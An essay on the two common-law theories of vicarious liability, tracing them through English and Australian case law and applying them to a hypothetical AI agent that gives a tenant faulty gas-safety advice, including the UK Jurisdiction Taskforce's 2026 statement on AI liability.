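# Master's Tort and Servant's Tort: Two Theories of Vicarious Liability and What They Mean for AI Agents

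## The two theories and how each makes an employer liable

When a delivery driver carelessly hits a pedestrian while working, the pedestrian can usually claim compensation from the driver's employer as well as from the driver. This is because of vicarious liability, the rule that an employer is liable for harm an employee does in the course of employment, even if the employer is not at fault. The rule is centuries old, and civil law countries such as Germany have their own versions of it. But Kiefel (2017), in *Vicarious liability in tort*, a speech she gave as Chief Justice of Australia, called it "something of an anomaly", since one person pays for an injury that another caused.

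Common lawyers have long disagreed about why the driver's carelessness makes the employer liable. On the master's tort theory, the law treats the driver's act as the employer's own and then judges the employer by the employer's own duties. On the servant's tort theory, only the driver commits a wrong, and the law makes the employer answer for the driver's liability. ("Master" and "servant" are older words for employer and employee.) The two theories give the same result in most road accidents. They can give different results when the employer and whoever does the work are in different legal positions. An AI agent's legal position is about as different from its deployer's as it could be, because the agent has no legal personality.

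A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue. The driver's tort is negligence. To prove it, the pedestrian must show that the driver owed them a duty of care, that the driver broke that duty, and that the breach caused the injury. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person or class of people. Anyone who drives on a public road owes this duty to the other people using it, so its existence is rarely in doubt.

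The employer is liable only if the driver was acting in the course of employment, meaning that the conduct was closely enough connected with the job for the employer to answer for it. In the High Court of Australia's *CCIG Investments Pty Ltd v Schokman* (2023), four of the judges looked at what the employee was actually employed to do, taking function, place and time into account. An employee can do something unauthorised, even criminal, and still be within the course of employment. For example, a driver who breaks the company's speed rules to finish the round is still delivering parcels. But if the driver takes the van out on a Sunday to move a friend's sofa, he is on what courts have long called a "frolic", and the employer is not liable. The employer is also not liable merely because the job gave the employee an opportunity to do harm.

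### Two chains of reasoning

Both theories need the course of employment, but they use it for different jobs. On the servant's tort theory the chain runs like this:

1. The driver owes the pedestrian a duty of care.
2. The driver breaks it and injures the pedestrian, so the driver is liable.
3. The driver was acting in the course of employment.
4. The employer must therefore bear the driver's liability.

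The employer does not break any duty. Justice Fullagar gave a classic statement of this view in the High Court of Australia's *Darling Island Stevedoring and Lighterage Company Limited v Long* (1957), describing the employer as liable for "a breach of duty resting on another and broken by another". He answered the objection that such a liability was impossible by citing the old rule that a husband was liable for torts his wife had committed before they married, even if they had not yet met. Lord Denning put the same theory as two questions in *Young v Edward Box and Co Ltd* (1951): is the employee liable, and if so, must the employer "shoulder the servant's liability"?

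The master's tort theory starts from the act instead:

1. The driver drives carelessly in the course of employment.
2. The law treats that driving as the employer's driving.
3. The employer owes the pedestrian a duty of care.
4. The driving falls short of reasonable care, so the employer has broken its own duty and is liable for doing so.

This list does not include the driver's liability. The driver will normally be liable too, but the employer's liability does not depend on it. Justice Kitto, who sat with Fullagar and disagreed with him on this point, wrote that at the second step the employer takes on the employee's conduct "with all its objective qualities", but without any wrongfulness that the conduct has because of considerations personal to the employee. That the van was going too fast for the street is an objective quality. Whether this driver owed this particular person a duty,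 or had a private defence against being sued, is personal to the driver and is not attributed to the employer.

Both theories make the delivery driver's employer liable, and Kitto explained why. The pedestrian has a right against everyone not to be injured by careless driving, so the driver and the employer owe the pedestrian duties that are identical in nature and extent. The driving therefore breaches the duty of whichever of them it is attributed to. Justice Taylor agreed, and thought the point went well beyond negligence. If an employee damages someone's goods or trespasses on their land, the same act would infringe the owner's rights whoever did it, so it may be "of academic interest only" to insist that the employer answers for the act and not for the tort.

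Hiscock (1958) found the third step of the master's tort chain hard to accept in a case note on those judgments, *Darling Island Stevedoring & Lighterage Co. Ltd. v. Long*. The employer might have been working in an office hundreds of miles away when the van hit the pedestrian, and it seemed "extremely artificial" to Hiscock to say that such an employer owed the pedestrian a duty of care.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because the master's tort theory doesn't require the employer to supervise the driving. The duty is the ordinary one not to hurt people by careless driving, and the employer can breach it only when some driving counts as the employer's. If anything in this theory is artificial, it is the attribution in step two. But the servant's tort theory also has an awkward step, the fourth, which makes someone liable who has broken no duty. Fullagar more or less accepted this.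 He thought the courts had adopted the rule "as a matter of policy" and that it did not really need a juristic rationale.

### Twine v Bean's Express

The English case *Twine v Bean's Express Ltd* (1946) shows the difference between the two duties. A firm with a Post Office contract employed a man to drive its van and expressly forbade him to give lifts. He gave one anyway to a Mr Twine, who was travelling between two Post Office premises. On the way the van ran into a bus, and Twine died.

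The trial judge, Justice Uthwatt, held that the employers did not have to pay, although the servant's tort theory seems to make them liable. The driver knew that Twine was in the van and owed him a duty to drive carefully. He drove carelessly and could have been sued for it, and he was on his proper route, doing his employers' work. But Uthwatt held that the law attributes to an employer what the employee does, and that a court must then ask whether the employer, in its own circumstances, owed the victim a duty. Employer and employee usually owe the same duty, but Uthwatt called this "a coincidence, not a rule of law", and the firm had owed no duty to Twine.

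Kitto explained the result a decade later by noticing that the course of employment comes into the case twice. The driving was part of the driver's job, so his careless driving counted as the firm's. Letting Twine ride was a separate act. The firm did not know he was in the van and had no reason to expect it, so it could owe him a duty only if the driver's permission counted as its own. The driver had no actual or apparent authority to give that permission. In law, therefore, the firm had driven carelessly but owed Twine no duty. If the same collision had hurt a passenger on the omnibus, the firm would presumably have been liable for the same driving.

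On this reading, the master's tort theory narrows liability, because an employer that had no duty to the victim is not liable even if the employee was clearly at fault and clearly at work. The theory can also widen liability. Suppose the driver has an immunity, a rule that protects a person from being sued however wrongful their conduct was. The servant's tort chain then probably fails at its second step, but the master's tort chain does not depend on whether anyone can sue the driver.

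*Twine* may be weak support for the master's tort theory, because the Court of Appeal upheld the result on what looks like a different ground. Lord Greene described the driver as "doing two things at once". He was driving the van from one place to another, which was within the scope of his employment, and giving a lift, which was totally outside it. Hiscock thought this fully explained the result. On that reading, the driver was acting outside his employment when he gave the lift, so vicarious liability never arose, and the case is no evidence for the theory.

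That reading is possible, but it doesn't explain why the employer was not liable for the driving. The lift put Twine in the van, but the driving killed him, and Lord Greene had just said that the driving was part of the job. To reach the court's result without looking at the employer's own duty, one has to say that the same act of driving was inside the employment with respect to the people on the omnibus and outside it with respect to Twine. Uthwatt's explanation is tidier, because duties of care routinely vary from victim to victim and the scope of a job does not, though it may not have been the better policy. In *Rose v Plenty* (1975), where a milkman had let children help on his round against orders and one of them was hurt, the Court of Appeal declined to follow *Twine* and held the employer liable.

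### Where the dispute came from

The two theories arose partly from the order in which the rule developed. The standard history, written by the American scholar John Henry Wigmore in the 1890s and retold by Justices Edelman and Steward in their separate judgment in the High Court of Australia's 2023 case, has three stages. From the fourteenth century, an employer was liable only for acts he had commanded or assented to. In the eighteenth, as trade grew and employees worked with less supervision, courts began to imply a command from the employer's general instruction to do a class of acts. In the last stage, courts gradually stopped speaking of commands and spoke instead of the "scope" or "course" of employment, and employers became liable for acts they had never authorised and might have forbidden.

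The move away from requiring an actual command began, on most accounts, with Sir John Holt, Chief Justice in the late seventeenth century. According to Kiefel, who follows Wigmore here, it was a reaction to attempts to limit liability to cases where the employer had commanded the very act complained of. Holt would have held employers liable when their men ran a cart into another cart and spilled its wine, or when a blacksmith's man injured a horse while shoeing it. His reasons varied: in one case the employer was at fault for choosing a bad servant, and in another he had impliedly undertaken that the servant would take care. Later judges fell back on a Latin maxim, *qui facit per alium facit per se*, meaning that whoever acts through another acts himself. Harold Laski, a British political theorist, objected in *The Basis of Vicarious Liability* (1916) that "Latin may bring us comfort but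 it will not solve our problems." The maxim is true when the employer gave the order, but it is a fiction in the cases that need explaining, where he did not.

At the first stage, the law had only something like the master's tort theory, under which a man who orders an act is treated as doing it himself. Edelman and Steward think that at the third stage courts still attributed authorised acts to the employer but began to attribute liability as well. Kitto read the old law differently, and had good evidence from procedure. An action in trespass was once available only for direct force, and indirect harm required a different action, called case. An employee who ran someone down was liable in trespass, but his employer, unless he had ordered the act, was liable only in case. If the courts had been passing the employee's liability up to the employer, the employer should have faced the same action.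 But a thorough master's tort theory does not predict this rule either, since it would treat the driving as the employer's own direct act. Kitto conceded that the judges seem to have felt this was "carrying strict logic too far".

The phrase "vicarious liability" came late and added confusion. Sir Frederick Pollock, an English jurist, claimed to have invented it. Kiefel dates the coinage to an 1888 letter to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, but that looks too late, because Kitto found the phrase in their correspondence as early as 1877 and Pollock used it in an 1882 essay. Pollock first wrote "vicarious liability for a servant's act", and he described the fiction involved as treating the agent's act as the principal's, which is the language of the master's tort theory. The shortened phrase suggests the opposite, that one person bears another's liability.

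Sir John Salmond's textbook had a similar influence. In the first edition, in 1907, he wrote that an employer was liable for a wrongful act he had authorised, and also for "a wrongful and unauthorised mode of doing some act authorised" by him. Courts across the common law world adopted this as their test for the course of employment. Edelman and Steward complain that it conflates two ideas, since the first half is ordinary agency, in which a principal is liable for acts done with his authority, and the second is something else. By the third edition, in 1912, Salmond was writing that a master is liable for any "tort" his servant commits in the course of employment. Robert Megarry called that an error in a 1953 note in the *Law Quarterly Review*, arguing that the master is liable for the servant's negligent or intentionally wrongful *act*, and that whether the servant is himself liable is immaterial.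 Even Denning had changed his view by then. Two years after telling courts to begin with the employee's liability, he wrote that one may call it "a vicarious act, if one pleases, but not as a vicarious liability". Swain (2019), in *A Historical Examination of Vicarious Liability*, thinks the history of this argument partly explains why the modern law is still incoherent.

Glanville Williams, a Welsh legal scholar, set out the dispute in "Vicarious Liability: Tort of the Master or of the Servant?", published in the *Law Quarterly Review* in 1956. This report takes his argument from quotations by later judges and commentators. According to Kitto, Williams blamed Pollock's phrase for much of the belief that employers are liable for their employees' torts. Kitto also drew on the article for older authorities in which employers are liable for their employees' acts. Hiscock, who took the other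 side, called the article a comprehensive analysis and noted that Williams preferred the master's tort theory, which Kitto later adopted.

But Williams allowed, in a sentence that Edelman and Steward quote, that a legal system could have room for both doctrines: "vicarious responsibility" properly so called, which attributes liability, and "vicarious conduct", which attributes acts. The two judges agree, and say that the ideas only need different labels.

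Edelman and Steward still disagree with Kitto about when an employee's act counts as the employer's. For Kitto, everything an employee did in the course of employment counted as the employer's act, authorised or not. Edelman and Steward attribute an act only where the defendant authorised, procured or ratified it, or shared in a joint enterprise, though they would do so for any principal and not just for employers. They treat everything else an employee does at work under the attribution of liability. If a driver hits a pedestrian while speeding against orders, Kitto would treat the employer as having driven badly, while Edelman and Steward would make the employer pay for the employee's bad driving.

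## Cases in which the two theories give different answers

*Statute and Theories of Vicarious Liability* (Dietrich and Field, 2019) gives three short examples in which the two theories lead to different results. In each, an employee does something wrongful at work and injures someone. The last column of the table adds what courts have done on similar facts.

| Employee | Employer liable on the master's tort theory? | Employer liable on the servant's tort theory? | What courts have done |
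|---|---|---|---|
| A firefighter with a statutory defence for acts done in good faith | Yes | No | Usually not liable |
| A husband whose wife, the victim, cannot sue him | Yes | No, unless the rule only blocks the lawsuit | Liable (England, 1953) |
| A supervisor who alone has a statutory duty to make a ship's hatch safe | No | Yes | Not liable in Australia; in England, liable unless the statute excludes it |

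Neither theory matches the last column all the way down.

### Employees whom the victim cannot sue

In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a husband and wife both worked for the defendant, Morgan. The husband carelessly left a trapdoor open and the wife fell through it. An 1882 statute still barred most tort claims between spouses, including claims for personal injury, so Mrs Broom sued Morgan instead. The Court of Appeal held Morgan liable.

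All three judges relied on the master's tort theory. They treated the husband's failure to close the trapdoor as Morgan's own, and Morgan had no immunity because he was not married to Mrs Broom. Denning used the phrase "vicarious act" in this case. He also offered a fallback argument under the servant's tort theory, that the bar might only have stopped the wife from suing her husband, without cancelling his wrong. The husband would then have committed a tort, his liability could pass to Morgan, and Morgan would be liable under both theories.

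Lord Justice Hodson, who sat with Denning, did not accept the fallback. The High Court of Australia also rejected it in *Tooth v Tillyer* (1956), where an employer had to compensate a wife injured by her husband's carelessness and sought reimbursement from him. The court held that the husband had no liability at all, so the employer could not recover from him. Dietrich and Field point out that both decisions protected the wife's compensation, and that by the 1950s the immunity no longer matched social attitudes. Geoffrey Sawer, commenting on *Broom* in 1953, thought judges were "driven towards a particular conclusion" by policy and then looked for concepts to fit it. He may well be right about the motive, but the reasoning in *Broom* is still the clearest application of the master's tort theory in an English appeal court.

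Denning soon put the point more broadly. In *Staveley Iron v Jones*, a case about a crane driver, he said in the Court of Appeal that the employer "remains responsible even though the servant may, for some reason, be immune". The House of Lords disapproved of this statement in 1956. Lord Morton thought the only question was whether the crane driver had been negligent. If he had not been, the employer was "surely under no liability at all". Morton said that Denning's words were true of duties that the law places on the employer personally, but that where liability is vicarious, the employer is immune if the employee is.

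Fullagar thought this settled the matter in favour of the servant's tort theory. In the High Court of Australia the following year, Kitto read the case much more narrowly. He thought the Lords were objecting only to holding an employer to a stricter standard of care than the employee. On his reading, an employer is not liable if the employee was careful, but can be liable for a careless employee who has a personal defence. This fits Lord Reid's speech, which referred to *Broom* and, as Kitto understood it, accepted that result. It is hard to reconcile with Lord Morton's speech, because his sentence was about immunity, not the standard of care.

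Later courts have mostly let the employer share the employee's immunity. In *Commonwealth v Griffiths* (2007), the New South Wales Court of Appeal held that a government laboratory was not liable for evidence its employee gave in court, because witnesses are immune. In *Parker v Commonwealth* (1965), Justice Windeyer said the employer also shares the immunity of servicemen in combat, and that it made no difference which theory was correct.

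The master's tort theory can accommodate these cases. A witness is immune because the witness is giving evidence, so if the law treats the laboratory as giving that evidence, it can also give the laboratory the immunity. A husband's immunity came from his marriage to the claimant, so attributing Mr Broom's carelessness to Morgan did not make Morgan immune. Dietrich and Field accept that this argument reconciles the cases with the theory, but they don't think it explains them. In *Griffiths*, for example, the court extended the immunity to stop people from relitigating finished cases.

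Statutes that protect employees who act in good faith are more of a problem for the master's tort theory. In *Bell v Western Australia* (2004), a state surveyor negligently failed to require a manufacturer to ensure that a houseboat's door would stay shut while the boat was afloat, and the boat sank. A statute protected the surveyor because he had acted in good faith, but it did not mention the state. The Western Australian Court of Appeal held that the state was not liable either, partly because courts had generally rejected the master's tort theory. Only the servant's tort theory leads to this result, because on the master's tort theory the state would be treated as having carried out the survey itself and would need its own defence, which the statute did not give it.

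### A duty that only the employee owes

In *Darling Island v Long* (1957), the servant's tort theory favoured the victim. Alfred Long, a wharf labourer in Sydney, was working at a ship's hatch when a beam came loose and threw him into the hold. Regulations required anyone leaving a hatch beam in place to fasten it at each end with "stout bolts" before loading began, and imposed a fine of £100 on the "person-in-charge". All five judges of the High Court of Australia held that the "person-in-charge" was the foreman on the spot, not the stevedoring company that employed him.

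Long had already sued the company for negligence and lost before a jury. He now sued for breach of the regulation, a claim that might also have stopped the company from arguing that he was partly to blame.

The plaintiff should have won on the servant's tort theory. The foreman had a duty to bolt the beam and failed to do so in the course of his employment, so the company was answerable for his liability. Two of the three judges in the court below had held the company liable for much the same reason. But the plaintiff should have lost on the master's tort theory. Under that theory, the law attributes the foreman's failure to the company, but the regulation didn't require the company to bolt anything, so the company did nothing wrong. Kitto and Taylor decided the case on that ground. Justice Webb also wrote that the law does not attribute the employee's liability to the employer, citing *Twine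 v Bean's Express*. So three of the five judges rejected the servant's tort theory, although later Australian judges said that Fullagar's view had prevailed.

Fullagar agreed that Long should lose, mainly because the regulation put the duty on one person, and Long needed a statutory duty that rested on the employer. Justice Williams, with whom Fullagar agreed, said that holding the employer liable would "enlarge the scope" of the regulation. Fullagar added that a breach of statutory duty is not properly a tort, and he thought the dispute between the theories had "no real bearing on the present case".

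Few people accept the claim that it is not a tort. Dietrich and Field reject that claim, as does Robert Stevens, an Oxford law professor and the main modern defender of the master's tort theory. The argument about enlarging the regulation is better, but it is hard to reconcile with Fullagar's own theory. He described vicarious liability as always making one person liable for the breach of a duty that rested on another. He needed a reason why that should stop when the duty comes from a statute.

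The House of Lords started from the opposite presumption in *Majrowski v Guy's and St Thomas's NHS Trust* (2006). It held that an employer is vicariously liable for an employee's breach of a statutory duty unless the statute expressly or impliedly excludes this. Lord Nicholls said that the "employee's tort" approach was "now settled law" in England and disapproved of *Darling Island* so far as it rested on the master's tort theory. But he thought the result in *Darling Island* could stand, on the basis that those regulations excluded the employer's liability.

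Cases like this one lead Dietrich and Field to their main conclusion that judges usually decide what the statute requires and then cite whichever theory supports the answer. Their best evidence is the history of government liability in Australia. In the early twentieth century, courts held that the government was not liable when a police officer or other official misused a power that the law gave to the official personally. The reasoning leaned towards the master's tort theory, since the official was not acting for the government and the act was not the government's. Parliaments later gave many officials good-faith defences. Where a statute did not mention the government, courts generally kept the government immune, but they now cited the opposite theory, servant's tort, as in *Bell*.

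Legislatures can also choose a theory. A New South Wales statute makes the Crown liable for "the tort" of a person in its service, which Justice Basten took in 2005 to require Fullagar's analysis. Australia's federal Sex Discrimination Act makes an employer liable for an employee's acts as if the employer "had also done the act", which is Kitto's analysis. Dietrich and Field's argument is convincing for cases like these, but it is weaker where no statute gives an answer, because judges then need another basis for their decision, and in *Broom* they used the theory.

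### Employees who are children or mentally ill

A third kind of employee has no special immunity or duty but may be unable to commit the tort because of youth or mental illness. Such an employee is the closest human parallel to a machine. None of the cases described so far was decided on this point, so what follows is partly an inference from what the judges said about other issues.

Neither youth nor mental illness is a general defence in tort. In *McHale v Watson* (1966), the High Court of Australia held a twelve-year-old who had thrown a sharpened metal rod to the standard of care expected of a child his age, and found that he had not been negligent. Courts make less allowance for adults with a mental illness. In *Carrier v Bonham* (2001), the Queensland Court of Appeal applied the ordinary standard to a man with schizophrenia who had stepped in front of a bus, and held him liable. Neither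 case concerned vicarious liability, but they suggest that in negligence the two theories will disagree about child employees more often than about mentally ill ones.

Suppose a firm has a thirteen-year-old push a loaded handcart through a market, and he hits a shopper. His carelessness would be negligent in an adult but is normal for a boy of his age. On the servant's tort theory, he has committed no tort and there is no liability for the firm to bear. Lord Morton's question in *Staveley* gives the same answer. On the master's tort theory, the firm is treated as having pushed the cart in that way, and a firm cannot ask for the allowance that the law makes for children. It should be liable. (In practice the shopper would also sue the firm for giving a child the job.)

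The nearest judicial support for that second answer is Kitto's view, in the High Court of Australia, that considerations personal to the employee do not carry over to the employer. Age certainly looks like such a consideration. But Kitto was explaining why an employer is not liable when only the employee has a duty. In the handcart case, the personal consideration excuses the employee, and the question is whether the employer can still be liable. Kitto would probably have said yes, since he agreed with Megarry that the employee's own liability is immaterial. The difficulty is that Lord Reid said in *Staveley* that an employer is not liable when the employee was "not guilty of fault". Kitto took "fault" to mean carelessness, as an objective quality of the conduct. If it means falling below the standard that applies to that employee, the firm is not liable.

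The master's tort theory helps less with torts that require intention. If an employee is so ill that he doesn't know he is hitting anyone, he has no intention to attribute to the employer, and attributing the blow alone would not make the employer liable for an intentional assault. According to Dietrich and Field, Stevens thinks that an employee's state of mind is not attributed, though a New South Wales court said in 2007 that an employee's intention is attributed along with the act. So the theory can make an employer liable despite the employee's incapacity mainly in negligence, where the law judges conduct by an objective standard.

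The High Court of Australia came close to this problem in *CCIG Investments v Schokman* (2023) but did not have to solve it. A resort worker named Hewett returned drunk to staff accommodation at about 3 a.m. and urinated on a sleeping colleague. The colleague, who had a history of narcolepsy, suddenly lost muscle control. The trial judge found that Hewett had been only semi-conscious and had probably meant to use the toilet. The High Court still treated the act as negligent, and the claim failed because the act had no real connection with Hewett's job.

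### Where the law stands

The servant's tort theory is so settled in English law that judges now have trouble explaining a statute that allowed for the master's tort theory. In the UK Supreme Court case *X v Lord Advocate* (2025), a lawyer alleged that a Scottish sheriff, a type of judge, had assaulted and harassed her, which he denies. She argued that the Crown was vicariously liable. She lost because the Scottish Government can't tell a sheriff what to decide or how, so their relationship is not "akin to employment".

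Her claim relied on the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, which ended the Crown's general immunity in tort. Section 2 makes the Crown liable "in respect of torts committed by its servants or agents". A proviso bars such claims unless the act would have given rise to "a cause of action in tort against that servant". On the servant's tort theory, the proviso seems redundant.

Lord Reed and Lord Burrows, writing for the court, said that the purpose of the proviso was "not immediately obvious". They noted two suggestions by Glanville Williams. It might have been a precaution to ensure that the Crown benefited when its servant had the defence of act of state, or it might have covered a husband who injured his wife while driving for the Crown. But they found it hard to see how the proviso could matter today, because a tort by the servant "is now accepted to be a pre-requisite for vicarious liability".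 In this paragraph, which they described as minor, the judges assumed the servant's tort theory without naming either theory.

Stevens (2025) replied in the email thread *X v Lord Advocate* on the Obligations Discussion Group, a mailing list for private law scholars. He thinks the proviso makes perfect sense on the master's tort theory. Under *Broom*, an employer can be liable even though the employee is personally immune, so Parliament needed the proviso to stop people from getting around Crown servants' immunities by suing the Crown, for example when a judge defames someone in a judgment.

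That example is weak because another subsection already bars claims over anything done in a judicial role. The husband who injures his wife is a better example. Even so, the proviso doesn't prove that the master's tort theory was the law in 1947, and the words "torts committed by its servants" are evidence against it. Jason Neyers, a Canadian law professor, suggested earlier in the thread that Parliament added the proviso because the basis of vicarious liability was still unsettled. This seems the most likely explanation, since a careful drafter who didn't know which theory the courts would choose would have wanted the same result under both.

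Stevens also makes two more general arguments against explaining vicarious liability by the usual policies, which are to spread losses, deter carelessness and make businesses pay for the risks they create. He says these policies do not explain why the employer is liable only if someone else has committed a tort, since a business also creates risks through its careful employees. Nor do they explain why the employer is liable even if the employee would have done the same thing without the job. Both features make sense if the employee's act counts as the employer's, as it does when one person authorises another to throw a punch.

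The first argument is strong, but attribution creates a problem that Williams noticed. If an employee carelessly injures himself at work, a strict master's tort theory suggests that the employer has carelessly injured him and should pay. The servant's tort theory avoids this result because nobody is liable to himself. Dietrich and Field also note that Stevens needs the master's tort theory for his wider view of tort law, in which a defendant is liable only for infringing the claimant's rights.

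Australia has kept both ideas but separated them. Edelman and Steward proposed this in *Schokman*, and the High Court of Australia adopted much the same scheme in *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024), by a majority that included them. In that case, an assistant priest had sexually abused a five-year-old boy at the boy's home in Victoria in 1971. The priest was not an employee of the diocese, and the trial judge did not find that he was its agent, though the bishop had at least as much control over him as an employer would have. The lower courts held the diocese vicariously liable because the relationship was akin to employment, but the High Court reversed that decision.

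According to the Australian Government Solicitor's summary of *Bird v DP* (2024), the majority distinguished the following:

- **Agency.** The law attributes an act to the defendant if it was done for the defendant with express, implied or apparent authority. The majority thought "vicarious liability" was the wrong name for this.
- **Vicarious liability proper.** The law attributes the wrongdoer's liability to the defendant, but only if the wrongdoer was the defendant's employee and acted in the course of employment.

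In *Bird*, the High Court of Australia held that the diocese was not vicariously liable because the priest was not its employee. The court treated non-delegable duties, which require a defendant to ensure that care is taken whoever does the work, as a separate category. According to *Vicarious Liability Hits a Dead End Down Under* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025), courts in England, Canada, New Zealand, Ireland and Singapore would at least have asked whether the relationship was close enough to employment. *Vicarious Liability and the Triumph of Form in Bird* (Gomes and Mohseni, 2025) calls for legislation to reverse the decision.

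*Bird* keeps both ideas, but it is inconsistent with Kitto's version of the master's tort theory because it attributes acts only where there was authority. Neyers (2024), in *HCA on Vicarious Liability of bishop for priests*, objected that there is no principled reason to use a narrower test for acts than for liability.

The difference would matter to someone like Mrs Broom. Under the Australian scheme she could not rely on her husband's liability, because under *Tooth v Tillyer* he had none. She would have to show that leaving the trapdoor open was an authorised act, which presumably nobody had authorised. She might still succeed if the court described the act more broadly, as looking after the premises. In the High Court of Australia, Edelman and Steward accepted that a car owner can be "driving by his agent" when someone else drives negligently on the owner's behalf and under the owner's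 control, although no owner authorises negligent driving.

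## What each theory says when an AI agent causes the harm

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little step-by-step human direction, and its deployer is the company that puts it to work. Suppose a property company uses an AI agent to answer its tenants' emails. A tenant writes that the boiler keeps cutting out, and the agent replies in the company's name with gas-safety instructions that are wrong for that boiler. The tenant follows them and starts a fire that does £40,000 of damage to the tenant's belongings.

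Nobody at the company was careless. The managers bought a well-regarded system, a gas engineer checked the material it worked from, and staff tested it on hundreds of old queries and kept checking samples of its messages. None of these checks revealed the fault. The tenancy agreement or a gas-safety statute might give the tenant some other claim, but we can leave those aside for now.

### £40,000 or nothing

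On the servant's tort theory, the tenant gets nothing. The company's liability depends first on the worker owing the victim a duty of care. The agent can't owe one because, unlike humans and companies, it has no legal personality, which is the capacity to hold legal rights and owe legal duties. So neither the agent nor any human at the company has committed a tort, and there is no liability for the company to bear.

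On the master's tort theory, the company probably owes £40,000. If the law treats the message as the company's act, the company is liable only if it owed the tenant a duty of care and the message fell below reasonable care. It almost certainly owed that duty, since anyone who answers tenants' questions about gas can foresee that a wrong answer may hurt them. A careful property company would not have sent the message. The managers' care in choosing and testing the system is no defence, just as a delivery firm can't escape liability by showing that it trained its driver well.

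English courts already place a similar duty on organisations. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a hospital receptionist misled a man with a head injury about how long he would have to wait, and he left before anyone had examined him. According to Foster's *Whose duty of care?*, the trust as a whole owed a duty not to give misleading information that might foreseeably cause injury, and non-clinical staff helped to discharge it. The court started from the organisation's own duty, as the master's tort theory does, although the case did not involve machines.

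Suppose a human clerk carelessly sends the same message. Both theories make the company liable for £40,000, because the clerk owed the tenant a duty and broke it at work. So on the servant's tort theory, the company can avoid this liability by replacing the clerk with software, even though the tenant suffers the same fire. *Tort Law and AI* (2024), a chapter in a handbook edited by Ernest Lim and Phillip Morgan, predicts that this gap in liability will appear as systems replace employees. It argues that tort law should be "tech-impartial", neither encouraging nor discouraging a new technology that carries the same risk as the old way of working.

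The master's tort theory also has a gap. Suppose a homeowner in another town finds the email address online and writes in. The company set up the agent to deal only with tenants, but the agent answers anyway. The answer may still count as the company's act, but the company may have owed the homeowner no duty, just as the firm in *Twine* owed none to a passenger it didn't know about. The homeowner would have a much better claim if the company had put the agent on a public web page and invited questions about gas. Under the servant's tort theory, the homeowner again has no claim. If a human clerk had answered, the company might be liable under that theory, because the clerk could have personally owed the homeowner a duty. The homeowner would still have to show that answering outsiders was part of the clerk's job.

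### The Taskforce's Legal Statement

English lawyers currently give the servant's tort answer. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. LawtechUK, which hosts the Statement, says that it covers harm that nobody intended and that its six drafters consulted a wider group of academics and practitioners. The Statement does not bind the courts, though they have cited the Taskforce's earlier statements.

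The Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. Whittaker, who was a member of the expert group, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the legal analysis in that case is the same as for any other employee's mistake.

The reasoning behind the conclusion assumes the servant's tort theory. According to Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), vicarious liability makes one person liable for "the torts of another person", and an AI system is not a person. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) states the premise more fully: the other person must be "itself liable for the harms caused by those actions". This requirement matches almost exactly the first question that Lord Denning told courts to ask in 1951. Kitto and the judges in *Broom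 v Morgan* would have rejected the premise, because for them the employer's liability did not depend on the employee's.

The Taskforce may still be right about English law as it stands, which is what it set out to describe. Both the House of Lords in *Majrowski* and the Supreme Court in 2025 treated the employee's tort as a requirement. Someone who held the master's tort theory could reach the same conclusion as the Taskforce by arguing that only a person can act. But that argument is about acts rather than liability, and it needs a separate defence. Whittaker, Mandagere and Mishcon de Reya report no such defence in their summaries of the Statement.

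The Taskforce came closer to attributing an AI's acts to a business when it dealt with false statements by chatbots. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a business may be responsible for a chatbot it holds out as communicating on its behalf. A court would probably treat what the chatbot on a business's own website tells customers as a statement by or for the business. This resembles the second step of the master's tort chain. But to decide whether the business was negligent, the Taskforce would look at the careless acts that permitted the output, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment, rather than the output itself.

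On that approach, the tenant loses. The message is the company's, but every human decision behind it was careful. Slaughter and May note that, unless a contract provides otherwise, the risk of harm without fault "typically lies where it falls", which here means on the tenant.

Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, a Sydney lecture, summarised the Statement more broadly, saying that businesses are likely to be liable if they use a chatbot to give consumers false information that harms them. That is probably true of most cases, since somebody will often have tested the chatbot badly, but it is too broad for cases in which everyone took care. *A response by the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers* (APIL, 2026) had already asked the Taskforce to look harder at such cases, where AI errors cause harm "without obvious human fault" and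 APIL expected victims to have trouble proving causation.

The Taskforce's position also has an awkward effect on human checking. If the company pays a clerk to read the agent's messages before they go out, and the clerk carelessly approves this one, the company is vicariously liable for £40,000. If the company never hires the clerk, the tenant must show that it was careless to let the agent write unsupervised, which will get harder as agents get better.

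### Objections to attributing the agent's acts

The most basic objection to applying the master's tort theory to AI agents is that only people act. On this view, an agent's output is an event, like a burst pipe, so there is no act to attribute to the company. The judges who developed the theory were all writing about human employees, and even companies have traditionally acted through humans.

One reply is that the law can attribute an act to someone without first deciding whether the thing that produced it is a person. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a paper by Gervais and Nay separates legal status from attribution and holds that attribution "can operate without status". Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, point out that the law has long imputed the acts of domesticated animals to their owners. The animal comparison is less helpful than it sounds, because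 a farmer whose cattle strayed onto a neighbour's land was strictly liable, so courts did not have to judge the animals' conduct by a standard of reasonable care.

A simpler reply is that the company did act, because it sent its tenant an email. If a company's billing software prints the wrong amount, the company has sent a wrong bill. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, similarly treat AI as its user's instrument. The agent chooses its words more freely than billing software does, but Soh, in *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions*, argues that programming still constrains an AI system's actions, so its autonomy need not prevent attribution.

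This reply works well for messages, which have a sender, but less well for physical machines. If the company's boiler explodes, the explosion is not the company's act, and it is unclear why that should change if software controls the boiler. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) distinguishes machines that perform, with a degree of independence, tasks that only people used to perform, such as driving or surgery. It proposes treating these machines as "pure legal agents without legal personhood", whose behaviour can make the deployer liable but never the machine. Some cases are borderline, such as a thermostat, which does a job that a caretaker once did, but the gas message is not one of them.

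Huberman also describes such a machine as committing a tort, which looks like a concession to the servant's tort theory. Under the master's tort theory, the machine doesn't have to commit a tort. Its conduct only has to breach the company's duty once the law treats that conduct as the company's.

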